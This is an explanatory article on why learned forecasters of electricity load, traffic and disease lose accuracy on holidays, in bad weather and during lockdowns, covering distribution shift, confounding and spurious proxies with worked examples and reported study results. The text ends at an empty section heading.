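# Why learned forecasters fail when holidays, weather and other context change, and whether removing spurious correlations helps

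## What does it mean for a forecaster to be out of distribution?

A time series is a set of measurements in time order, such as a region's hourly electricity use or weekly flu cases. A forecaster is a model that maps a window of recent measurements, sometimes with extra inputs such as a holiday calendar, to future values. Grid operators, transport planners and hospitals use these forecasts. Most modern forecasters learn the mapping from past data and tend to do well while the future resembles that data. Their accuracy can drop when a public holiday, a snowstorm or a lockdown changes the conditions around the series, which are called its context.

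Learned forecasters may fail in new contexts partly because they rely on spurious correlations, which are relationships that help prediction in the training data but do not hold elsewhere. Researchers have developed several families of methods to remove these correlations. Whether such a method can help depends on what has changed, and the usual term, "out of distribution", covers changes that have little in common.

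### The forecasting task

A forecaster of hourly electricity demand, for example, reads the last L hours, the lookback window X, and predicts the next H hours, the horizon Y. With L = 168 and H = 24, it reads a week and predicts a day. The last known hour is the forecast origin. Practitioners get training examples by cutting one long series into many overlapping pairs of lookback and horizon, a procedure that *Dish-TS* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sets out formally. A year of hourly data has 8,760 values and yields 8,569 such pairs.

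Training then picks the parameters θ that minimize the average error over the n pairs:

(1/n) Σₜ loss( f(Xₜ; θ), Yₜ )

This is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It gives every pair the same weight, whatever day the pair falls on. *Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning* (Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2024) points out that ERM also uses any correlation that lowers the average loss. ERM does not check whether that correlation will last.

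A forecaster is normally tested on the end of the series, because people will use it on times later than its training data, whereas an image classifier can be tested on a random sample of the data. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes two ways to run such a test. All forecasts can start from one cutoff (a fixed origin), or the cutoff can move forward through the test period, with the model forecasting again from each new position (a rolling origin). Either way, the test data come from a later period, so the usual machine-learning assumption that training and test data share one distribution may not hold. The paper defends shuffled testing for some purely autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own recent values, but the supporting results cover only stationary series, whose distribution stays the same over time.

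### What can shift

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each lookback window together with each continuation. Liu and colleagues define the out-of-distribution problem as a difference between this distribution in training and in testing, where the test distribution is unknown when training takes place. The joint distribution factors into two pieces:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) describes which inputs turn up, and P(Y|X) describes what follows a given input. Either can move.

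A covariate shift changes only P(X), the distribution of the inputs. Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, list seasonal fluctuation and replaced or recalibrated sensors as causes. A concept shift changes only P(Y|X), the distribution of outcomes given the inputs, and they attribute it to outside interventions and evolving system dynamics. They add that the two are often hard to separate in practice. A lockdown, for example, produces traffic readings that are rare or absent in the model's training data, and it also changes the traffic that usually follows a quiet morning.

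Terms for distribution shift vary between papers. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (Zhao, Liu and Prakash, 2025) uses "temporal shift" for a change in the marginal distributions and "concept drift" for a change in the conditional ones, and notes that others call these virtual and real drift. Fan and colleagues instead ask whether lookback windows at different times differ from one another, and whether a lookback differs from its own horizon. A lookback can differ from its horizon even when the data the model sees in use have the same distribution as its training data. If demand climbs every morning, for example, the hours before dawn always have a lower mean than the hours after, and ERM can learn that pattern.

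### A changed mixture of contexts

A forecaster that sees only X has to average over the contexts c in which X might have occurred. The rule of total probability gives the average exactly:

P(Y|X) = Σ_c P(Y|X,c) P(c|X)

P(Y|X,c) is the relationship between X and Y within one context c, and P(c|X) is the probability of that context given the lookback X. P(Y|X) can change because the weights P(c|X) change, even if the relationship within each context stays fixed.

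Suppose a bike-hire scheme records about 1,000 trips on a working day and 600 on a public holiday, and the lookback contains only trip counts. In the training data, a holiday follows an ordinary-looking week 3 percent of the time, so the mean of Y given that lookback is 0.97 × 1,000 + 0.03 × 600 = 988. If the operator then uses the model in a part of the year when holidays are closer together and the share is 25 percent, the correct mean is 900. Anyone comparing only X and Y would report a concept shift, even though people hire as many bikes as before on both working days and holidays. Even in training, the forecast of 988 was 12 trips too low on working days and 388 too high on holidays.

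Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of Time-Series Forecasting*, found this pattern in real data. They trained Autoformer, a neural forecaster, on illness records. Its errors averaged zero over the whole training set, but not within either of the two phases of the cycle that they examined separately. They call the problem context-driven distribution shift and define it by the inequality P(Y|X) ≠ P(Y|X,C). Taken literally, the inequality means only that context carries information the lookback lacks. That looks more like a vulnerability than a shift, because training and test data can satisfy the inequality and still have the same joint distribution.

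Chen and colleagues' formula for the mixture also weights each context by its overall frequency P(c), but the law of total probability requires P(c|X). The two are equal in general only if the lookback X carries no information about the context, and Chen and colleagues assume that context influences both past and future data. After a week of falling temperatures, for example, the probability of snow is higher than its yearly frequency. Weighting by P(c) instead gives the answer to a causal question, which is what would follow X if someone had set X by hand.

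Liu and colleagues use the conditional weights and take influenza as their example. Outbreaks are more common in winter, so the probability of an unobserved outbreak given the same inputs differs between seasons, and P(Y|X) differs with it. P(Y|X,c) can change too. If many of the bike scheme's customers start working from home, the figure of 1,000 trips is out of date. In general, data on X and Y alone are not enough to tell whether the weights or P(Y|X,c) changed.

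Whether a forecaster faces a concept shift therefore depends partly on its inputs. If the bike model has a holiday flag, the change from 3 to 25 percent becomes a covariate shift, because the flag is on more often but the right forecast for each setting of the flag stays the same. *Black-Mamba* (2026) similarly separates variation that the observed inputs explain from drift that remains after conditioning on them. Zhao and colleagues argue that outside variables have a more stable relationship with the target when they are measured over the horizon as well as the lookback. However, they note that the horizon values are typically unknown when the forecast is made and may be as hard to predict as the target.

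### What the forecaster can know in time

That obstacle is more serious for some kinds of context than for others. *$t_0$* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of pretrained forecasters, defines an information cutoff after which the model observes only covariates (inputs other than the series itself) whose future values are already available. It splits covariates into past-only and known-future ones. That division is slightly too coarse here because "known" values can include guesses. *LightGTS-Cov* (2026), for example, counts both weather forecasts and pre-announced dispatch plans as future-known. A dispatch plan may change, but a weather forecast has error built in. Dividing contexts into three groups works better.

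| Context | Examples | Available at the forecast origin | Difficulty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | Public holidays, scheduled events | The value for every step of the horizon | There may be few past cases to learn from |
| Forecast with error | Temperature, rain, snow | A prediction, usually worse further ahead | Errors in the weather forecast carry over |
| Unforeseen | Road accidents, sudden lockdowns, new epidemics | Nothing, until the event shows up in data or news | No input can carry it before then |

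Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, in the section *5.6 Forecasting with regression*, distinguishes ex-ante forecasts, which use only information available at the time, from ex-post forecasts, which may use the actual later values of the covariates but never of the target. The distinction makes no difference for holidays, since the calendar is fixed beforehand, but using the actual later weather can make a model look considerably more accurate than it would be in practice. *Lift Out, Kick In* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecaster that takes event schedules over both windows as given. This is fair for holidays and planned events, but the tests also supply the actual weather instead of a forecast. The results are therefore ex-post with respect to weather, and an operator relying on weather forecasts should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

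The rows of the table describe a context at a particular forecast origin. A crash at eight o'clock is unforeseen at 7:55. By 8:10 it may appear in an incident feed or as falling speeds in the lookback. A lockdown belongs in the bottom row until the government announces it. After that, its start date is a known calendar date, although its effect on demand may still be unknown.

### Rare contexts and absent ones

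In three years of hourly data, Christmas Day accounts for 72 of 26,280 hours, or about 0.3 percent. Data collected before a country's first lockdown contain no lockdown hours. Papers call both contexts out of distribution, but the remedies differ. For a rare context, the training data hold some evidence about P(Y|X,c), and a holiday flag, or pooling the same holiday across many cities, can help a model learn more from it. For an absent context, they hold no direct evidence, so the forecast depends on what the model carries over from other conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (Wu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) describes training data as a weighted sum of hidden domains, each with a weight above zero. That sum can include a rare context, with a small weight, but not an absent one.

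A rare context need not involve a distribution shift. If Christmas is one day in 365 both in training and in use, the two joint distributions can be identical, and a bad Christmas forecast then comes from a poor fit or a missing input. It counts as a shift only if one treats Christmas alone as the test distribution and compares it with all the training data. Many reported failures on holidays probably involve rare contexts like this. The distinction is even less clear for combinations of contexts, since a training set can contain many snowy days and many holidays but no snowy holidays.

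A condition can also be missing from the training data because of how the data was split. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a random split that puts every Sunday in the test set, so the model is trained without any. A better split fixes this, but no split helps with an abrupt break that lies beyond both the training and test data. They warn that even a rolling-origin test would then grossly underestimate future error.

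### How an average conceals a bad regime

Researchers usually condense a test into one of two numbers. With yᵢ for the true value and ŷᵢ for the forecast, the mean absolute error and the mean squared error are

MAE = (1/n) Σᵢ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

MSE = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. MAE is in the units of the series, so an error in miles per hour cannot be compared with one in megawatts, and many papers rescale the data first. The choice of measure also affects what a model learns. The same textbook explains in *3.4 Evaluating forecast accuracy* that minimizing absolute error leads to forecasts of the median, while minimizing squared error leads to forecasts of the mean. In the bike example with 25 percent holidays, the mean is 900 but the median stays close to 1,000. A forecaster trained on MAE would almost ignore the holidays, because doing so minimizes its MAE.

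Mean squared error (MSE) gives large errors far more influence than mean absolute error (MAE) does. In Zhu and colleagues' ride-hailing test, AutoARIMA-X, a classical statistical method with covariates, had about 2.4 times the MAE of the simple linear model DLinear and roughly 130 times its MSE. A small number of very large errors must account for most of that gap, because errors spread evenly over the test set could not produce it.

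Both measures are averages over the test set, and an average over everything is also a weighted average over regimes, groups of times or places that share a context. With w for a regime's share of the test data,

overall MAE = Σ_r w_r MAE_r

A forecaster can do badly in a rare regime without raising its overall error much. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, tested three time-series foundation models on two traffic speed datasets. Such models are pretrained on many series and used on new ones without further training. Their mean absolute error was about 3 mph overall but reached 11 mph during transitions between free-flowing and congested traffic. In those transitions, the models' 90 percent prediction intervals, which should contain the true speed nine times in ten, contained it as little as 55 percent of the time.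 The overall error stayed low because most readings came from free-flowing traffic. These regimes are states of the traffic itself more than outside conditions, but an overall average can hide errors during snow or holidays in the same way.

The overall MAE responds little to errors in transitions. Suppose, for illustration, that transitions make up 5 percent of the readings. They then contribute 0.55 mph of the 3 mph MAE. Halving the error in transitions would lower the overall MAE by less than a tenth, and a model could match that gain by reducing its error on the easy readings by 0.3 mph. MSE would be more sensitive. If all errors within a regime were the same size, transitions would account for about half of the MSE, compared with 18 percent of the MAE. But a single MSE figure still wouldn't show where the large errors fell.

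*Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) criticizes both measures for ignoring when in the horizon an error occurs, and calls for measures that account for timing, such as the deviation at peak time or the time a forecast takes to recover. Reporting MAE separately for each regime is simpler, but it requires labeled regimes and enough test data from each. A test year contains only one Christmas, and the error on that day may depend as much on that year's weather as on the forecaster.

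## How much accuracy is lost on holidays, in bad weather and during disruptions?

A forecaster's error may triple on a public holiday because holidays are hard for every method, or because the model has lost its usual advantage over simple methods. Comparing the model with a simple baseline on the same days helps to tell these apart. If M is the model's error, B is the baseline's error and R = M/B, then

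M_special / M_ordinary = (B_special / B_ordinary) × (R_special / R_ordinary)

Many studies report only the left side of the equation. The first factor on the right measures how much harder the special days are for the baseline. The second measures the model's loss of skill, and it exceeds 1 when the model's lead over the baseline shrinks. The equation always holds, but the size of each factor depends on the baseline. On holidays, a different baseline can reverse the conclusion.

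### Public holidays

Electricity load (the demand on a grid) falls on public holidays because offices and factories close, and its daily profile changes shape. *Modeling public holidays in load forecasting* (Ziel, 2018) compared several treatments on German data, such as removing holidays from the dataset, treating them as Sundays or giving them their own indicator variables. Modeling holidays could cut the error by more than 80 percent in holiday periods and by about 10 percent in the rest of the year. An 80 percent cut means the model without holiday information had five times the error, so most of its error in holiday periods came from the missing input. The gain on ordinary days probably arises because many models use the load from a day or a week earlier as an input, and that value is misleadingly low just after a holiday.

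Foundation models have the same weakness when they receive only the series. Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026), in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, tested four of them on nine hourly datasets from energy, transport, traffic and water, with a year of test days for each. Each one-day forecast started at midnight. To calculate the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), they divided a model's MAE by the average error that copying the value from a week earlier would have produced over the lookback. A MASE of 1 means the two errors are equal.

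In the table below, models "with calendar" also received the average past value for each hour of the week, counting holidays as Sundays. The calendar average in the second row is a baseline that uses this average as its forecast.

| Forecaster | Ordinary days, no calendar | Holidays, no calendar | Ordinary days, with calendar | Holidays, with calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hour last week | 0.97 | 2.94 | – | – |
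| Calendar average | – | – | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.64 | 2.23 | 0.62 | 1.25 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 0.77 | 2.82 | 0.68 | 1.16 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.74 | 2.16 | 0.73 | 1.23 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.60 | 2.12 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

Without calendar information, Chronos-2 had 3.5 times as much error on holidays as on ordinary days. Part of that increase reflects difficulty, measured by how much a simple baseline's error also rose, and the rest reflects lost skill relative to that baseline. If the baseline is last week's value, difficulty accounts for a factor of 3.0 and lost skill for 1.2, so nearly all of the loss looks like difficulty. If the baseline is the calendar average, the factors are 1.4 and 2.5, and most of the loss looks like lost skill. The calendar average is the more informative baseline because last week's value fails on a holiday Monday for the same reason as the model, which is that neither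 uses anything that marks the day as different. All four models had errors 29 to 45 percent lower than the calendar average's on ordinary days and 38 to 83 percent higher on holidays.

When given the calendar, the models beat the calendar average on holidays too, by 19 to 35 percent, but their holiday errors were still 1.6 to 2.0 times their ordinary ones. This ratio is a better guide to how hard holidays are to forecast, though it is probably too high because the lookback was only 8,192 hours, or about 49 weeks. The input for a Christmas Day forecast therefore never included the previous Christmas.

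Demand also takes time to return to normal. *Rule-based Autoregressive Moving Average Models for Forecasting Load on Special Days* (2018) examined half-hourly French load from 2001 to 2009. Load on the days next to a holiday was below normal for the time of year but well above the load on the holiday itself, so a yes-or-no holiday flag describes these days badly. In Germany, load stays low throughout the Christmas period, so *Spatial Weather, Socio-Economic and Political Risks in Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (2024) treats 18 December to 6 January as one long holiday. Kreusel and colleagues used a standard software list of public holidays, which classes most of those twenty days as ordinary. This probably raises the measured error on ordinary days a little and makes the loss of accuracy on holidays look smaller.

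On the first day back at work, forecasts can instead be too low. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) breaks individual Chronos-2 forecasts into contributions from each input. On one such day, the holiday flag correctly raised the forecast, but the previous day's low load pulled it down, leaving it too low.

Forecast accuracy can fall sharply for smaller groups of customers. *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities* (2025) tracked a neural network's forecasts for one energy community, a group of users who share energy. The network's daily error was around 10 percent on most days from October to mid-December and peaked over Christmas. On one day the error reached 36.6 percent because the forecast was too high from noon to midnight. These figures compare the network only with its own performance on other days, so they do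 not show how much of the extra error arose because demand was harder to predict and how much because the network lost skill.

Some special days are easier to forecast than ordinary ones. Vasulkar, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting*, studied a university building in Delft. Two models that received holiday and opening-hours indicators, the tree-based XGBoost and a penalized linear regression, had slightly lower errors on non-workdays than on workdays. A nearly empty building uses little electricity and its use rarely changes unexpectedly, which limits the error in kilowatt-hours. Percentage errors could still be higher on non-workdays. With calendar and weather inputs, the foundation model TimesFM 3.0 forecast holidays better but workdays and weekends slightly worse. Its overall MAE hardly changed,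 so that figure alone doesn't show these differences.

### The 2020 lockdowns

Unlike holidays, the first COVID-19 lockdown had no precedent in the training data. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, measured its effect on forecasts of French national electricity load. Their main model was a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds together smooth effects of temperature, time of year and other inputs, including the load one day and one week earlier. They trained it on data from 2012 to August 2019. For comparison, they ran ARIMA, a classical method, using only past load. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error for each period.

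| Model | 1 Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.10 | 5.44 | 5.59 |
| GAM, unadjusted | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| GAM, adapting from the lockdown's start | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Weighted combination of models | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

In the first month, the unadjusted GAM's error was 3.5 times its earlier level, and its lead over ARIMA shrank from 66 percent to 11 percent. ARIMA's error rose by a factor of only 1.3. If that rise reflects how much harder load became to forecast, the GAM's lost skill accounts for the remaining factor of 2.6. The factor of 1.3 may overstate the added difficulty, because load was lower in the lockdown than in the preceding winter, so the same error in megawatts was a larger percentage of it. ARIMA's root mean squared error fell slightly, from 3,341 to 3,248 MW, while the GAM's rose from 1,085 to 2,961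 MW.

The adapted GAM gives further evidence that much of the loss was avoidable. Obst and colleagues kept the shape of each effect and multiplied it by a weight, which a Kalman filter updated after each new observation. They let the weights change sharply at the start of the lockdown, which a grid operator could also have done because the date was public. With these changes, the error fell to 2.73 percent in the first month and 1.62 percent afterwards, not far above the level before the lockdown. All of these figures are ex-post, because they use observed temperatures.

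Adapting a model to lockdown requires lockdown data, and France had none on the first day. Italy had locked down a week earlier, so Obst and colleagues adjusted an Italian model to Italy's lockdown data and applied the same changes to the French model. This reduced the root mean squared error over the first two days from 3,005 to 1,984 MW. The advantage did not last, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. In the final period, the Italian adjustment alone gave an error of 6.09 percent, almost twice that of the unadjusted GAM.

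A cruder method treated every day as a Saturday, since weekday profiles had come to resemble Saturday's. On its own, it had an error of 6.09 percent in the first month, worse than the unadjusted GAM. Adding it to the weighted combination lowered the error from 3.01 to 2.54 percent, because its underestimates of demand offset the other models' overestimates.

### Rain, snow and heat

Evidence on weather is thinner, and some of it concerns demand rather than forecast error. *Beyond Sunny Skies* (2026) reports traffic volumes in Xi'an, China, from December 2023 to February 2024. The daily average was 10,080 on dry days, 9,856 on days with up to 1 mm of precipitation and 9,331 on wetter days. Traffic on the wetter days was about 7 percent lower than on dry days, and a forecaster calibrated to dry days would overestimate it by roughly that much if nothing in its lookback showed signs of rain.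 Part of the gap may be unrelated to rain, because the sample includes the Spring Festival, when traffic peaks before the holiday, drops during it and rebounds afterwards.

*Quantile-Physics Hybrid Framework for Safe-Speed Recommendation under Diverse Weather Conditions* (2026) reports errors by weather type for a model that recommends safe driving speeds from connected-vehicle and road-weather data. The model's mean absolute error was 1.41 mph in clear weather, 2.50 mph in rain and 3.52 mph in snow, but the snow figure comes from only 17 time windows, compared with 2,490 for clear weather. The share of windows with an error of at most 5 mph fell from 97 percent in clear weather to 88 percent in snow, where only two windows exceeded that limit. These results are consistent with snow making speeds harder to predict. They do not show whether a simple rule would have lost as much accuracy, and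 recommending safe speeds is a different task from forecasting traffic hours ahead.

Heat had little effect on the accuracy of the Californian load forecasts in *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026). Over 113,376 hourly predictions, made up to 48 hours ahead, the correlation between temperature and absolute error was 0.16, so temperature linearly explains less than 3 percent of the variance in error. Above 30 °C the mean error was 3.4 percent higher. Because air conditioning raises demand in hot weather, the errors may not have grown as a share of load.

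*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) tested 24 model configurations on 38 Iraqi houses over a year, in a city where extreme heat is normal. Errors were smallest on hot days and largest on cold days, both for the learned models and for a baseline that repeats the value from the same weekday. Because the baseline followed the same pattern, cold days seem to be harder to forecast whatever the method. Every model missed the start of the heating season, when consumption departed from its recent pattern. A long hot summer gives a forecaster many similar days to learn from, so accuracy probably depends more on how abruptly the weather changes behavior than on how extreme the temperature is.

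In the Iraqi test, adding recorded weather and other covariates to past consumption increased the error over the first seven days of the forecast. The MAE rose from 5.53 to 5.65 kWh per day for Chronos-2 and from 5.66 to 6.31 for the neural network N-HiTS. Both models were still more accurate than the baseline, which had an error of 7.05, but N-HiTS's advantage over it shrank by almost half. The weather records may have been unreliable, so this is weak evidence against weather inputs in general.

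### Transitions in traffic

The three foundation models that Wang and colleagues tested had errors of about 11 mph in traffic transitions, but so did their baseline. The baseline was a lookup table for each road sensor that takes the current speed and draws from the speeds that followed similar readings in the training data. For forecasts an hour ahead on the San Francisco Bay Area data, the lookup table had an MAE of 11.05 mph in transitions, and the models had MAEs between 11.04 and 11.33 mph. Overall errors were just as close, at 3.11 mph for the lookup table and 3.04 to 3.09 mph for the models. Transitions were therefore hard for every method tested, and the models had almost no advantage over the lookup table even overall.

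The Los Angeles data are less clear. The models' overall error was about 6 mph, less than half the lookup's 12.9 mph, but in transitions the lookup was slightly more accurate, with an error of 9.5 mph compared with 9.7 to 10.0 mph for the models. That would be a large loss of skill, but the lookup's error was higher overall than in transitions, so it must have been higher still in free-flowing or steadily congested traffic, which should be easier to predict. Something unusual in the data or the lookup may explain this, so the Bay Area comparison seems safer to rely on.

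Wang and colleagues' definition of a transition also makes transitions look harder to forecast. They label a test window free flow if every speed reading in the forecast period was above 55 mph, congestion if every reading was below 25 mph, and transition otherwise, so the label isn't known when the forecast is made. Suppose traffic on a busy road breaks down on one morning in five. Predicting free flow every morning minimizes MAE, but that forecast will be badly wrong on the mornings that are labeled as transitions. Holidays, by contrast, are known from the calendar before the forecast is made.

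The same problem affects the prediction intervals. A correct 90 percent interval can leave out a breakdown that has a 4 percent chance of happening, and it would then cover none of the cases where that breakdown happens. Coverage of 55 percent in transitions therefore doesn't prove a fault. The stronger evidence is that the models did worse than the lookup, a simple baseline. The lookup's intervals contained the true speed in about 82 percent of the same cases, while the models' coverage ranged from 55 to 80 percent across the two datasets. Traffic near a breakdown tends to end up either fast or slow, and the models put most of their probability on speeds in between.

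Wang and colleagues replaced some of each model's samples with draws from the lookup whenever past data suggested that a change was likely. Coverage for the worst case, Chronos-Bolt on the Bay Area data, rose from 55 to 71 percent. However, the intervals became about 50 to 80 percent wider, which may be too wide for some users to plan around.

### What overall scores leave out

Larger comparisons of foundation models mostly report one error per dataset. In *Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting*, Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues (2026) ran Chronos-2 on ten transport datasets without further training. It beat the historical average on most of them, including hourly New York bike flows, where its MAE was 4.78 trips compared with 5.97. It did worse than the historical average when forecasting Los Angeles traffic speeds an hour ahead, with an MAE of 4.72 mph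 compared with 4.19. We can learn little from these results about unusual conditions, because four of the ten test periods last less than a week and may contain no holiday or storm.

In power systems, a foundation model may do poorly even without an unusual event. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (Za'ter and Hodge, 2026) tested five such models on day-ahead forecasts of Texas load. Without further training, the models had average errors of 7.8 to 12.3 percent of peak load. Training them further on local data from 2017 lowered this to between 2.8 and 3.1 percent, while two conventional neural networks trained on the same data reached 3.6 and 3.8 percent. Part of the initial error may come from the short input history, which Za'ter and Hodge set to twice the forecast horizon where the model allowed it. For a day-ahead forecast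 that is two days, so a model forecasting Monday received data only from the weekend. They did not analyze holidays or extreme weather separately, and the gain from local training could be smaller or larger in those conditions.

Some overall scores may also be too high. *Severe but Harmless* (2026), an audit of Chronos-2 and TimesFM under distribution shift, warns that standard benchmarks appear word for word in public pretraining data. A model that has already trained on the test period could appear to handle a past holiday or storm well and still fail on the next one. Kreusel and colleagues chose datasets that, to their knowledge, none of their four models had been pretrained on, so their holiday figures are less likely to have this problem.

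## How does a forecaster learn a relationship that later fails?

The foundation models in Kreusel and colleagues' test had no calendar, so they had to forecast working days and holidays from past values alone. A forecaster without a calendar learns a compromise between the two kinds of day that depends on how common each was in the training data.

### Context as a confounder

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing the Unseen*, use such a graph to separate two sources of correlation between past traffic X and future traffic Y:

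X → Y

X ← C → Y

A forecaster's input (the past) and its target (the future) can be correlated in two ways. The past can affect the future directly, as when a queue at 8:00 delays the cars that arrive at 8:10. A context C can also affect both, which creates a correlation between them and makes C a confounder. Ji and colleagues give the example of heavy snow, which makes people drive more cautiously and can cause severe congestion outside the rush hour.

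ERM fits whatever correlation the two paths produce together. Suppose a bike-hire station sometimes records 50 trips in a morning. In the training data, 80 percent of these mornings fall on rainy workdays, when 60 trips follow in the evening, and 20 percent fall on holidays, when 100 trips follow. The forecast f with the least squared error minimizes

0.8 × (60 − f)² + 0.2 × (100 − f)²

which gives f = 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68. This forecast is 8 trips too high on a rainy workday and 32 too low on a holiday, and no evening in the training data had 68 trips. A model that also receives the day type makes no error.

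If the shares swap, so that 80 percent of the mornings with 50 trips are holidays, the mean squared error of the old forecast rises from 256 to 832, even though 60 trips still follow on rainy workdays and 100 on holidays. Retraining on the new mixture would move the forecast to 92 and bring the error back down to 256. The error could not go lower, because a forecaster that receives only the number 50 must make the same forecast on both kinds of day. Training for the worst case gives a forecast of 80, which is off by 20 trips on both. Back-door adjustment, which weights contexts by their overall frequency, would also produce a single number, so it cannot replace the missing day type either.

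A confounder can reverse the apparent direction of a relationship. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulated data in which Y rises with X in every environment, but the mean of a hidden confounder U differs between environments. A linear regression on the pooled data learned a negative relationship between X and Y. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment recovered the right direction, and adding a variable that carried information about U improved the predictions. The joint distribution of X and Y given U was the same in every environment, but this could not be checked without data on U.

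Context does not do this kind of harm if it affects Y only through X, because P(Y|X) then stays the same when the context changes. Liu and colleagues draw a related graph for influenza. Temperature affects the number of flu cases, while hospital records correlate with flu cases only because both vary with the season, and the share of records that concern flu also varies. If season affects flu only through temperature, a model given the temperature loses no accuracy by ignoring hospital records. Liu and colleagues also allow for unobserved causes, which weaken this conclusion. In Ji and colleagues' graph, context also affects Y directly, so discarding information about context reduces accuracy. Whether removing context-dependent correlations helps probably depends more on which graph is closer to the truth than on the method of removal.

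### Why time order matters

A forecaster's inputs come before its target, so the target cannot cause them, whereas a disease can cause the marks on an X-ray that an image classifier uses to detect it. Most spurious links in forecasting must therefore come from a shared context that affects both the inputs and the target. This is true even when the inputs seem to respond to a future event. Hotel bookings rise weeks before a festival, but the plan to hold it causes both the bookings and the later visitors. If the organizers cancel at short notice, the past bookings used as input are still high, but the visitors stay away.

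A learned relationship can also be a coincidence. Any two series that rise steadily will correlate over a short period, even if they have no common cause. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives the example of burglary rates and Neptune's distance from the Sun, and notes that the statistician Yule asked about such "nonsense-correlations" a century ago. A forecaster with many candidate inputs and a short history can easily learn one.

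In statistics, "spurious" normally describes a non-causal link due to coincidence or confounding. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely and judge a correlation by how it affects a model's behavior or performance. The word can therefore cover failures that need different remedies.

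### Four causes of failure

| Cause | Bike-hire example | What would reveal it | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proxy's link to the target breaks | Page views of a weather app stand in for rain, until the app starts sending alerts | Measured rain predicts trips as before, but page views do not | Drop, recalibrate or replace the proxy |
| A context is missing from the inputs | The model has no holiday flag | Errors have opposite signs on holidays and workdays, and adding the flag removes them | Add the context, or something that carries information about it |
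| Training data hold too few examples of a context | The model has a flag but only two past holidays | Holiday errors shrink as more holidays enter the training data | Collect more examples or pool similar places |
| The mechanism changes | Customers start working from home | The same day type, weather and morning count now lead to a different evening count | Retrain or adapt on data from after the change |

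### Proxies that stopped working

Google Flu Trends estimated influenza-like illness from search queries and published its estimates one to two weeks before the official figures. Google compared 50 million common queries with official data and built the model on the 45 that matched best, according to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* describes two later failures. The model missed the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic in 2009. After Google recalibrated it, it tracked the second wave better, but it overestimated the 2012–13 season and put the peak three weeks late.

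One common explanation for the overestimates is that people who were not ill searched for flu because they had read about it in the news. The 2009 failure may have had a different cause. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) note in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that the pandemic was the first opportunity to evaluate the system on a non-seasonal outbreak. Queries that people make every winter, for any reason, will match seasonal flu, and a search through 50 million candidates is likely to find some. Those queries no longer match flu cases when an outbreak starts in spring.

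More training data of the same kind does not prevent the errors that occur when a proxy fails. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a target equal to 2U + Z plus noise. One input measures U, and the other measures Z in training but −Z in the test. A regression on both inputs had a test MSE about 18 times its training MSE, however large the training set. But discarding the unstable input increases the error while the relationship holds. If there is very little noise, a predictor without that input has an MSE of about 1 in both periods, while the regression's MSE rises from almost 0 in training to about 4 in the test. Keeping the input would therefore give the lower average error if the sign were reversed less than a quarter of the time.

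It is harder to tell why mobile-phone data failed in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Reduction in mobility and COVID-19 transmission* covers 52 countries and treats mobility as a proxy for social distancing. In countries where the relationship changed, mobility explained a median of 74 percent of the variation in transmission before governments relaxed strict controls and 30 percent afterwards. Part of that fall could be statistical, because mobility explains less of the variation when mobility itself varies less, and it probably varied less after the initial drop.

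*It's complicated* tracked the relationship between mobility and infections across US counties for a year. Mobility strongly predicted infections from late February to late May 2020. In the most populous areas, the association largely disappeared over the summer and autumn, returned briefly around the new year and then weakened again. Nobody measured risky in-person contacts, and mobility is only a coarse proxy for them because a walk in the park and an indoor party can produce similar phone records.

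For South America, however, *Decoupling between SARS-CoV-2 transmissibility and population mobility* links the weakening to growing immunity from vaccination and infection. That would be a change in the mechanism, since the same contacts would cause fewer infections. The other explanation is that mobility has become a worse proxy for contacts. Data on mobility and cases look much the same either way, but surveys of actual contacts would help show whether contacts still lead to as many infections as before. Even this distinction depends on the inputs, because a forecaster that received the immune share of the population could treat immunity as one more context.

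### Missing context or missing examples?

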